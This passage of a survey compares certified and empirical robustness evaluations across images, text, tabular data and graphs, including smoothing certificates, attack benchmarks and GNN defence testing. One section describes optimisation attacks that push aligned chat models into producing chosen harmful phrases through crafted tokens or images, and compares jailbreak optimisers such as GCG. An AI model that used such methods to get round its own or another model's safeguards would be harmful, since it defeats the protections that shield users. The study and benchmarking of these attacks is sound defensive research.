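| Random synonyms | 0.3 | 35.2 | 0.0 | 33.0 |
| IBP bound | 74.2 | 75.0 | 63.0 | 64.7 |

The true robust accuracy is between 74.2% and 75.0% for the CNN trained with IBP, but could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2% for the one trained on random synonyms. IBP is therefore informative mainly for networks trained to keep its bounds tight. Jia and colleagues tightened the bounds partly by adding a trainable layer that rearranges the word vectors so that a box fits the synonyms more closely. Without this layer, they couldn't certify more than 52.2% of their development set.

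Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, whereas the genetic attack took over three hours. But accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%, and the certified CNN underfitted even its training data.

A separate box for each word allows the attacker to replace every word at once. To certify a budget of $k$ substitutions, Huang and colleagues take each sentence with a single substitution and move it $k$ times as far from the original. They then form the convex hull of these points and the original. Any sentence with $k$ substitutions at different positions is the average of $k$ of these points, so the hull contains it. IBP computes the bounds for the layers after the first.

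They used shallow networks and expected the bounds to loosen with depth. A small example shows why. Suppose two numbers each lie between $-1$ and 1. One linear layer computes their sum and difference, and the next recovers the original numbers by halving the sum and difference of those results. IBP gives intervals of $-2$ to 2 after each layer, although the second layer's outputs are just the original numbers. Ten such pairs of layers would make the intervals 1,024 times too wide. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that IBP gives no usable result on BERT for this reason.

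### Gaussian smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier $g$ from any classifier $f$, without tracking a network's layers, and certifies $g$ rather than $f$. To classify an input, $g$ adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of it and returns the label that $f$ chooses most often.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest $\ell_2$ radius that the votes alone can guarantee. Suppose that $f$ gives label A to noisy copies of $x$ with probability $p$, and an attacker moves $x$ by $\delta$. A particular noisy image $z$ could have come from either input, with the likelihood ratio

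$$\frac{\Pr(z \mid x)}{\Pr(z \mid x+\delta)} = \exp\left(\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 - 2\,\delta\cdot(z-x)}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The worst possible $f$ uses up its probability $p$ of choosing A on the images with the highest ratio, since these are common around $x$ and rare around $x+\delta$. The ratio falls steadily in the direction of $\delta$, so the region labelled A ends at a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Its distance from $x$ is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The attack moves the centre of the noise towards this boundary, and A's share of the votes becomes

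$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

As long as $\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, this is more than half, so A still wins. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the certified radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$. A change of length 0.5 could cut A's share to 61%, and one of length 0.8 could cut it to 38%.

The exact value of $p$ is unknown for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound from 100,000 noisy copies. The chance of certifying too large a radius was at most 0.1%. Even if all the copies get the same label, the certified radius can't exceed about $3.8\sigma$. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, each certificate took 110 seconds. The table shows the best noise level they tried for each radius.

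| $\ell_2$ radius | Accuracy without an attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Noise $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 | 49 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57 | 37 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57 | 19 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44 | 12 | 1 |

Training the smoothed classifier on adversarial examples raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 56%, according to *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). A radius of 0.5 is small compared with the usual attack budgets. Changing all 150,528 colour values of a photograph by 8/255 (eight colour levels) gives an $\ell_2$ distance of 12.2, while this radius allows every value to change by only a third of a level.

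### Random flips for discrete data

Noise can replace categories at random when the input is something like an occupation or an edge, to which adding 0.3 would be meaningless. In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019), each entry keeps its value with a fixed probability and otherwise switches to one of the other values with equal probability. The rest of the argument stays the same. The worst classifier still assigns label A where the likelihood ratio is highest, until the total probability of those inputs reaches $p$.

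Suppose entries are zeros and ones, noise flips each with probability 0.2, and A gets 90% of the votes at $x$. The attacker changes one entry to produce $x'$. The other entries have the same noise distribution at $x$ and $x'$, so the ratio depends only on the noisy value of the changed entry.

| Noisy value of the changed entry | Probability from $x$ | Probability from $x'$ | Worst-case votes for A at $x$ | Worst-case votes for A at $x'$ |
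|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in $x$ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Same as in $x'$ | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Label A keeps at least 60% of the votes, which certifies the prediction against any single change. With two changes, its share could fall to 30%, and a certificate would need $p$ above 0.969.

Lee and colleagues compared their certificates with an exhaustive search on black-and-white MNIST digits. They certified 92.1% of images against one changed pixel, while the true figure was 95.4%. For two changed pixels they certified 77.4%, while the true figure was 92.6%. Much of the gap arises because the certificates assume the worst classifier that could produce the same votes, and the real network is more robust than that. On ImageNet, they certified 53.8% accuracy against one changed colour value and 17.6% against seven.

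### Sparse data and graphs

Using one flip rate for all entries works badly for graphs because almost all possible edges are absent. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) gives the example of Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,810 papers with about six links each. Flipping each entry of its adjacency matrix with a probability of 1% would add around 28 random edges per paper, which would far outnumber the real ones. Yet a 1% rate is also too low to certify much.

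They therefore use two rates, $p_+$ for turning a 0 into a 1 and $p_-$ for turning a 1 into a 0. In one experiment, the noise removed 40% of the edges but added each missing edge with a probability of only 0.00002, or fewer than 200 new edges in the whole graph. The certificate also has two radii, one for entries an attacker adds and one for entries the attacker deletes.

Suppose the noise only deletes entries, with $p_- = 0.8$. If the attacker adds $a$ entries, the noise removes all of them with probability $0.8^a$, leaving an input that the noise could also have produced from the original. Label A's share is then at least $p \times 0.8^a$. Even with $p = 1$, this bound is 0.512 for three additions and 0.41 for four, so the certificate can never cover more than three.

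Deletions are easier to certify against. If the attacker deletes $d$ entries, noise on the original input would have removed the same entries with probability $0.8^d$. In the worst case, all the votes against A on the original input come from the draws that remove those entries, so the share of votes against A after the attack is at most $(1-p)/0.8^d$. With $p = 0.99$, this bound stays below half for up to 17 deletions.

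The table gives the average certified radius for a GCN on Cora-ML when the attacker changes the nodes' features, which record the words in each paper.

| $p_+$ | $p_-$ | Deletions | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Separate noise rates for additions and deletions improve the certified radii for both, although noise that only deletes barely improves the radius for additions. Edges were harder to certify than features, and added edges were the hardest, because a few new links can outweigh a paper's six real ones. Bojchevski and colleagues conclude that none of the graph networks they tested was really robust to edge changes. A certificate against deletions can still help if somebody has already added false edges, because it covers the original graph, which differs from the observed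 one only by deletions.

They also made the calculation much faster. Lee and colleagues had grouped the noisy inputs by the number of flips across the whole input, which took about four days for each radius and noise level on ImageNet. Counting only the entries that differ, as in the example above, gave the same certified accuracy in 2.5 milliseconds. For zeros and ones, $r$ changes give only $r+1$ groups, whatever the size of the graph.

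### What carries over between data types

All these versions of smoothing use noise, a vote and a worst case over likelihood ratios. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) states the framework in a form that does not depend on the data type, where a guarantee needs only a noise distribution around each input and a bound on how much a vote can change between two such distributions.

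The noise still has to suit the data. Gaussian noise can be used on binary inputs, and rounding each noisy value at 0.5 turns it into random flips. But for the same MNIST model, the Gaussian formula certified robustness to an average of 1.80 changed pixels, compared with 3.46 for the discrete formula. The Gaussian figure is lower because that formula must also hold for classifiers that use the exact noisy values, which rounding removes.

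Text needs another kind of noise if the attacker can insert or delete words, because the altered text then has a different length. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, delete words at random. Two texts that differ by a few edits can then leave the same remaining words, so their votes overlap. The parts that change between data types are:

| Data | Noise | Size of the change | What determines the likelihood ratio |
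|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Gaussian | $\ell_2$ distance | Position along the direction of the change |
| Categories | Random replacement | Number of changed entries | Noisy values of the changed entries |
| Graphs | Separate rates for adding and removing | Additions and deletions | Number of changed entries that the noise flips |
| Text with insertions | Random deletion | Number of word edits | Lengths of the texts and number of words kept |

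*AdaptDel* deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts. On Yelp business reviews, which average 134 words, it removes 90% of the words in a short review and keeps about 13 words of a long one. Its certificates covered an average of 0.99 edits, compared with 0.75 for a fixed deletion rate and 0.61 for a masking method that covers only substitutions. It predicted the star rating correctly for 57.0% of reviews, compared with 69.3% for the ordinary model.

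The paper also reports that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That corresponds to only four or five more edits, because if any of 50,000 words can go in each position, each additional edit to a 134-word review multiplies the count by about ten million. Even one edit can insert "not", which perhaps should change the label. *CluCERT* (2025), a smoothing method for language models, instead masks words and replaces them with similar ones, which keeps the noisy texts closer in meaning to the original.

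For small edge budgets, exact methods can avoid the loss from relaxation. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) either proves that no permitted set of edge changes alters a prediction or finds one that does. Its experiments covered total budgets of one to five insertions or deletions, some with a tighter limit at each node. For graph classification, its method handled networks of up to four layers, more than earlier exact methods could.

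Poisoning attacks change the training data, so certificates against them need another way to count changes. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) divides a graph's edges into partitions, so that inserting or deleting an edge affects only one partition. Moving an edge affects two, so it uses two units of the budget. For attacks that change both labels and edges, the certificate adds the number of changed labels to the number of edge changes.

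## Measuring robustness and comparing it across data types

For most models, the only robustness figure available is accuracy under some attack. These figures look alike across data types, but the limits on how much an attack can change the input have no common unit. For example, the limit of 8/255 that Liao and colleagues used for six types of input doesn't convert into a number of edited words or graph edges.

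Even for a single data type, a low attack success rate can have three causes: the model is robust, the budget is small, or the optimiser is weak. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the share of inputs that have an adversarial example within the budget, and let $F$ be the share of those inputs on which the attack finds one. Then

$$\text{attack success rate} = V(\epsilon) \times F$$

A success rate of 30% could mean that 30% of inputs are vulnerable and the attack finds all of them, or that 90% are vulnerable and it finds a third of them. A robust model and a small budget both lower $V$, the share of inputs that are vulnerable, and repeating the attack at several budgets helps to separate these two causes. A weak optimiser lowers $F$, the share of vulnerable inputs that the attack finds. This effect is harder to measure because $V$ is usually unknown.

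### How far image attacks fall short

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) estimated the shortfall for gradient attacks on images. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine classifiers and gave each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each image, they used the smallest successful change found by any of the attacks as the best known result.

Their score covers all budgets at once. Plot a model's accuracy against the budget, and let $A$ be the area under this curve for one attack and $A^*$ the area for the best known result. A stronger attack has a smaller area. With accuracy $a$ on unaltered images, and $\epsilon_0$ the budget at which the best known result brings accuracy to zero, the attack's optimality is

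$$\frac{a\,\epsilon_0 - A}{a\,\epsilon_0 - A^*}$$

For example, with $a = 0.9$, $\epsilon_0 = 1$, $A = 0.45$ and $A^* = 0.3$, the optimality is 0.45/0.6, or 75%. The table shows some averages, in percent, over five CIFAR10 models under the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

| Attack and software | Success with no limit on the change | Optimality |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted APGD, original code | 100 | 97.6 |
| BIM, Foolbox | 99.9 | 94.6 |
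| APGD, ART | 94.5 | 77.5 |
| FGSM, several libraries | 97.6 | 62.9 |
| DeepFool, Foolbox | 98.3 | 46.8 |

DeepFool almost always fooled the model, but it needed much larger changes than the best attacks. A test with no limit on the size of the changes would therefore not have revealed this weakness. On tabular data, He et al. rated DeepFool as the best compromise between success and small changes, so a ranking of attacks from one data type may not hold for another.

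The software mattered as much as the algorithm. Under the $\ell_1$ norm, APGD had an optimality of 90.9% with its original code and about 26% in the ART library. ART's version starts from five random points by default instead of one, and it used up its passes before it could try smaller perturbation budgets. On ImageNet under $\ell_\infty$, the original code did worse, scoring 39.1% against 97% for the version in the AdvLib library. The original used cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib used a rescaled margin between logits. A paper that reports only "accuracy under APGD" therefore leaves out the implementation and its settings, which can change the result greatly.

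No single attack reached 100%, so it makes sense to run several and keep the best result for each input. The true shortfall may be larger than these scores indicate, because they are measured against the best result from the attacks in the comparison, and a stronger attack might exist. The same score would work for edits to text or graphs, but if all the available attacks were weak, the best of them would still look nearly optimal.

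### Planting a solution

Another way to measure $F$ is to build a problem in which every input is known to be vulnerable. Then $V$ is 1 and the success rate equals $F$. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, did this for image defences:

1. Take an image and sample random points well inside its perturbation set and on the boundary.
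2. Run them through every layer of the defended network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the inner points from the boundary points. If it can't do so perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the attack from the original evaluation on this new classifier. Each boundary point is now an adversarial example, so an attack that finds none has failed.
5. Try about as many random points as the attack made queries, to check that the problem isn't too easy.

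Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Later attacks had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and the researchers broke the other two. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, since the new last layer may be easier for the attack to handle than the old one.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, adapted the idea to text. They left the model, GPT-2, unchanged and chose targets that they knew some input could produce. To find these, they put many short token sequences in front of a passage from Wikipedia and recorded the model's next token each time. The model almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama", for example, but after "The first name [Barack" it is likely to close the bracket instead. They used the rare token as the target, and the optimiser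 had to find a sequence that produces it.

The sequences had 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. Carlini and colleagues tried every sequence where possible, and otherwise a million at random. They chose targets that about one sequence in a million produced, so a million random attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. An optimiser ought to do better than that with the same amount of computation. They also gave the optimisers up to ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed, to see whether the extra tokens would make up for a weak search. The planted solutions are limited to those that brute force can find, and a real attack may depend on much rarer ones.

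The same researchers compared text and image attacks that tried to make chat models produce a chosen harmful phrase. In the text attack, an optimiser could choose 30 tokens in the user's message. The image attack targeted models that also accept pictures, and used PGD to change a picture's pixels for up to 500 steps with practically no limit on the distance. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of continuous inputs, because the image attacker had far more freedom as well as useful gradients. Thirty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 offer about 450 bits of choice, whereas a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels offers 1.2 million.

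Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text optimisers would succeed where those of early 2023 had failed. GCG, published later that year, did so in Fu and Wang's tests on Vicuna, one of the models Carlini and colleagues had studied. However, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that GCG tends to loop when searching for sequences of only two to five tokens, and had to be modified.

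*TROPT* (2026) compares 14 text optimisers, including GCG and the two from the 2023 study, ARCA and GBDA. It runs each optimiser 45 times per model, using 15 harmful instructions with three random seeds, and uses matching settings for GCG, ARCA and the older AutoPrompt. It then reports each optimiser's average rank. These ranks are a fairer comparison than figures from separate papers, but they don't measure $F$, because even the best of the 14 optimisers could miss most of the solutions that exist. Adding planted targets would be useful.

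### How targets and tuning change a ranking

On graphs, the choice of nodes to attack can matter as much as the choice of attack. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* covers seven attacks and eight defences (its main text lists nine) on six graphs. It reports over 453,000 experiments, about 354,500 of them training runs to choose the models' settings. The attackers could see the graph and its labels but not the target model, so they computed their edits on their own network.

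The table shows the percentage of target nodes on Cora that each attack made the model misclassify by changing one edge after training. GNNGuard is a defence that gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes.

| Attack | Plain GCN | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 8.1 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 6.8 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 6.8 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 8.4 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 6.7 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 8.4 |
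| L¹D-RND | 13.2 | 6.3 |

L¹D-RND is a simple baseline that uses no gradients. It chooses at random whether to add or remove an edge. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes and links the target to the one with the most neighbours. To remove one, it cuts the target's edge to a neighbour whose surroundings have large feature values.

On the plain GCN, the gradient attacks clearly beat this baseline, but their order is uncertain because only 2.8 percentage points separate PR-BCD from PGD, and the standard deviation between runs was about four points. On GNNGuard, the advantage over the baseline almost disappeared. On GRAND, another defence, the baseline was the best attack in 26 of 30 settings. Edits computed for an undefended network evidently lose much of their effect on a defended one.

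Each experiment targeted 50 correctly classified nodes: ten with the most neighbours, ten with the fewest, ten with the largest margin between the correct class and the next most likely, ten with the smallest margin, and ten chosen at random. Most earlier studies followed Nettack and selected nodes only by margin and at random, which tends to leave out well-connected nodes, and these are much harder to attack. On Cora, the three strongest attacks fooled undefended networks on 88% of nodes with one neighbour and 6% of nodes with fourteen. Also selecting nodes by their number of neighbours lowered attack success rates by 9.8 percentage points on average.

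Changing the mix of targets can also reverse the ranking of two attacks, because each attack's overall success rate depends on which targets are included. Suppose that attack A fools 80% of nodes with few neighbours and 10% of nodes with many, while attack B fools 60% and 30%. On a set of 30 nodes with few neighbours and 10 with many, A succeeds on 62.5% and B on 52.5%. On a set of 10 nodes with few neighbours and 30 with many, A succeeds on 27.5% and B on 37.5%.

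Model tuning has a similar effect. Many studies attack a network with fixed settings, but someone deploying one would choose the settings that work best on validation data. The effect of tuning on attack success ranged from a 16.4-point decrease to a 19.1-point increase, with an average absolute change of 5.2 points. Tuned models were generally easier to attack on Cora and Citeseer, but some were harder to attack on PubMed.

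The type of graph mattered even more. Linked papers in citation networks usually belong to the same class, but linked Wikipedia pages in the Squirrel network often don't. With one edge change, PR-BCD fooled a GCN on 69.9% of Squirrel targets, while Nettack fooled it on only 1.9%. On Chameleon, a similar network, no attack fooled GNNGuard because the defence had removed every edge, so a perfect score against edge changes can mean that the model has stopped using edges.

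### Attacks designed for each defence

The benchmark mainly measures how well attacks work when the attacker doesn't know the defence. Its developers also ran PR-BCD directly on defended models and found only marginal differences, but they treated attacks designed for a defence's particular mechanism as out of scope. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, by contrast, argues that a defence must be tested against an attack designed for it before it can be called robust.

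Its researchers sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven, usually the most cited in each category, before running any experiments. They first tuned the defences to be as robust as possible without losing ordinary accuracy. Then they designed an attack for each:

- They looked for obvious weaknesses, for example by testing every single edge change or by reusing edits that had worked on other models.
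- They replaced or removed parts of the defence that gave no useful gradient while they searched for edits, and tested the results on the complete defence.
- They changed the loss and tuned the attack's own settings, such as its step size.

SVD-GCN shows why a standard gradient attack may not be enough. This defence replaces the adjacency matrix with a simpler approximation that filters out many added edges, and the gradient through this step is unstable. To attack it, researchers weighted each possible edge by how well it would survive the filter, and used these weights in place of the unstable gradient. Accuracy on a version of Cora fell below 24% when the attack changed 2% of the edges. The attack took about three days to develop, compared with half an hour for an attack on another defence, which removes edges between dissimilar nodes.

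Measured robustness across the seven defences was 40% lower on average than under attacks made for an ordinary GCN. Robustness here is the area under the curve of accuracy against attack budget, as in *AttackBench*. For attacks on all nodes at once, the researchers counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores edges, since a defender whose accuracy falls below that level would do better to discard the graph. Almost half the defences did worse than a tuned, undefended GCN.

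GNNGuard was one of the seven, and deleting edges was unusually effective against it. In the 2026 benchmark, it was the best defence on citation networks, with attacks succeeding on only 5% of targets on average after one edge change. The two results are compatible because GNNGuard stops edits made for another model but does much less against an attacker who knows how it works. The benchmark result is useful to someone whose attackers can't find out about the defence, but it doesn't support a claim about worst-case robustness.

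In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023) adapted their attacks on single nodes to each model and still found three existing defences that did notably better than a plain GCN. As the attack budget grew, even these were less accurate than the network that ignores edges. Any robustness figure for graphs should appear beside that network's accuracy, because edge changes can't affect it.

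### When the true label changes

All these figures assume that the correct answer stays the same throughout the perturbation set. If it doesn't, the measured success rate can be too high or too low. Suppose an attack succeeds on half of a set of reviews, but a fifth of the successful edits changed the review's meaning. The true success rate is then 40%. Conversely, a model that keeps its old answer after an edit that changes the correct answer counts as robust, although it is now wrong.

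Swapping words using a synonym list is likely to change a text's meaning, as happened with the list that allowed "bad" for "good", and similarity scores don't rule this out. People therefore have to read a sample of the altered texts, including those on which the attack failed.

Reading doesn't help much with graphs, since few people could judge a paper's topic from a changed list of citations. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, therefore used artificial graphs in which they could calculate each node's most likely class. Each graph had 1,000 nodes in two classes, with about four links per node. Two nodes were linked with probability 0.63% if they shared a class and 0.15% if they didn't. Each node also had features that gave some evidence of its class.

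In such a graph, a link to a node of one class multiplies the odds in favour of that class by 0.63/0.15, or 4.2. If we ignore features and the pairs without links, a node with three links to class A and one to class B has odds of $4.2^2$, or about 18 to 1, in favour of A. Two more links to class B make the odds even, and a third makes B more likely, so a classifier that changes its prediction at that point is using the evidence correctly.

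The table gives the percentage of nodes whose most likely class changed when Gosch and colleagues added edges to nodes of the other class. In the last column, they could add up to two more edges than the node originally had.

| Accuracy possible from features alone | 1 edge | 2 edges | 3 edges | 4 edges | Original number plus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68.4 | 9.1 | 25.7 | 46.8 | 66.6 | 99.4 |
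| 83.4 | 4.4 | 14.1 | 28.8 | 47.0 | 80.5 |
| 92.6 | 1.9 | 6.2 | 14.3 | 25.7 | 51.7 |
| 99.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

Budgets that sound small can therefore change the most likely class of many nodes, unless the features alone almost determine it. Gosch and colleagues call a model over-robust if it keeps its prediction after the most likely class has changed. In one setting with weak features, 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness when the attack linked the target to the most similar nodes of the other class. Under Nettack, a stronger attack, the share was 11.4%. Correcting for changed classes did not affect the ranking of models under strong attacks, but it could change the ranking considerably under weak ones.

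Whether over-robustness is a fault depends on what the label means. If the label summarises a node's connections, such as the community a user belongs to, then new connections can change it. But a fraudulent account is still fraudulent after its owner links it to honest ones, and a paper's subject doesn't change because someone adds false citations. In these cases the edits change only the evidence for the label, so a defender wants the model to keep its original prediction. The best classifier for untouched graphs is then the wrong standard, because it treats every link as genuine. Images raise a similar problem. Gosch and colleagues cite earlier work that used human judges to find altered images whose true class had changed while the model's prediction had not.

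### What to report

Robustness figures for two data types can't be compared directly, because there is no way to convert, say, eight colour levels in an image into edges in a graph. Comparing how much each figure depends on the attack is more informative, for example by measuring $F$ on planted solutions or the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. Readers can make such comparisons only if each study describes its attack fully. Studies of every data type should report the number of steps and model runs, the loss, the software version, and results at several budgets. The table lists what else to report.

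| Data | Perturbation set | Budget | Optimiser | Validity check | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Norm ball, patch or rotation | Norm and size, or patch area | Several gradient attacks, best result per image | Valid pixels; people see the same class | Gradients through, or around, every step of the defence |
| Audio | Norm ball or masking threshold | Loudness relative to the recording | Gradient attack with a loss that suits the recogniser | Listening test; real playback if claimed | Filters and compression included in the attack |
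| Time series | Norm ball or warping distance; steps that may change | Size relative to the series' usual variation | Gradient attack and a gradient-free search | Distance between real series of different classes | Approximate gradients where the model uses discrete codes |
| Tables | Rows that satisfy all constraints | Money, or a limit for each column | Gradient attack, then a long search | Whether the attacker could submit the row | Any columns that the defence adds, recomputed after each edit |
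| Text | Permitted replacements, insertions and deletions | Number of edits or free tokens | Search or relaxation, with exhaustive or planted tests on short inputs | People judge the meaning of the final text | Search on the defended model, averaged over any randomness |
| Graphs | Edge, feature or node changes | Total changes, and changes relative to each node's links | Relaxed and greedy attacks; every edge if the budget is one | Whether the true class could change | Attack designed for the defence; accuracy of a network without edges |
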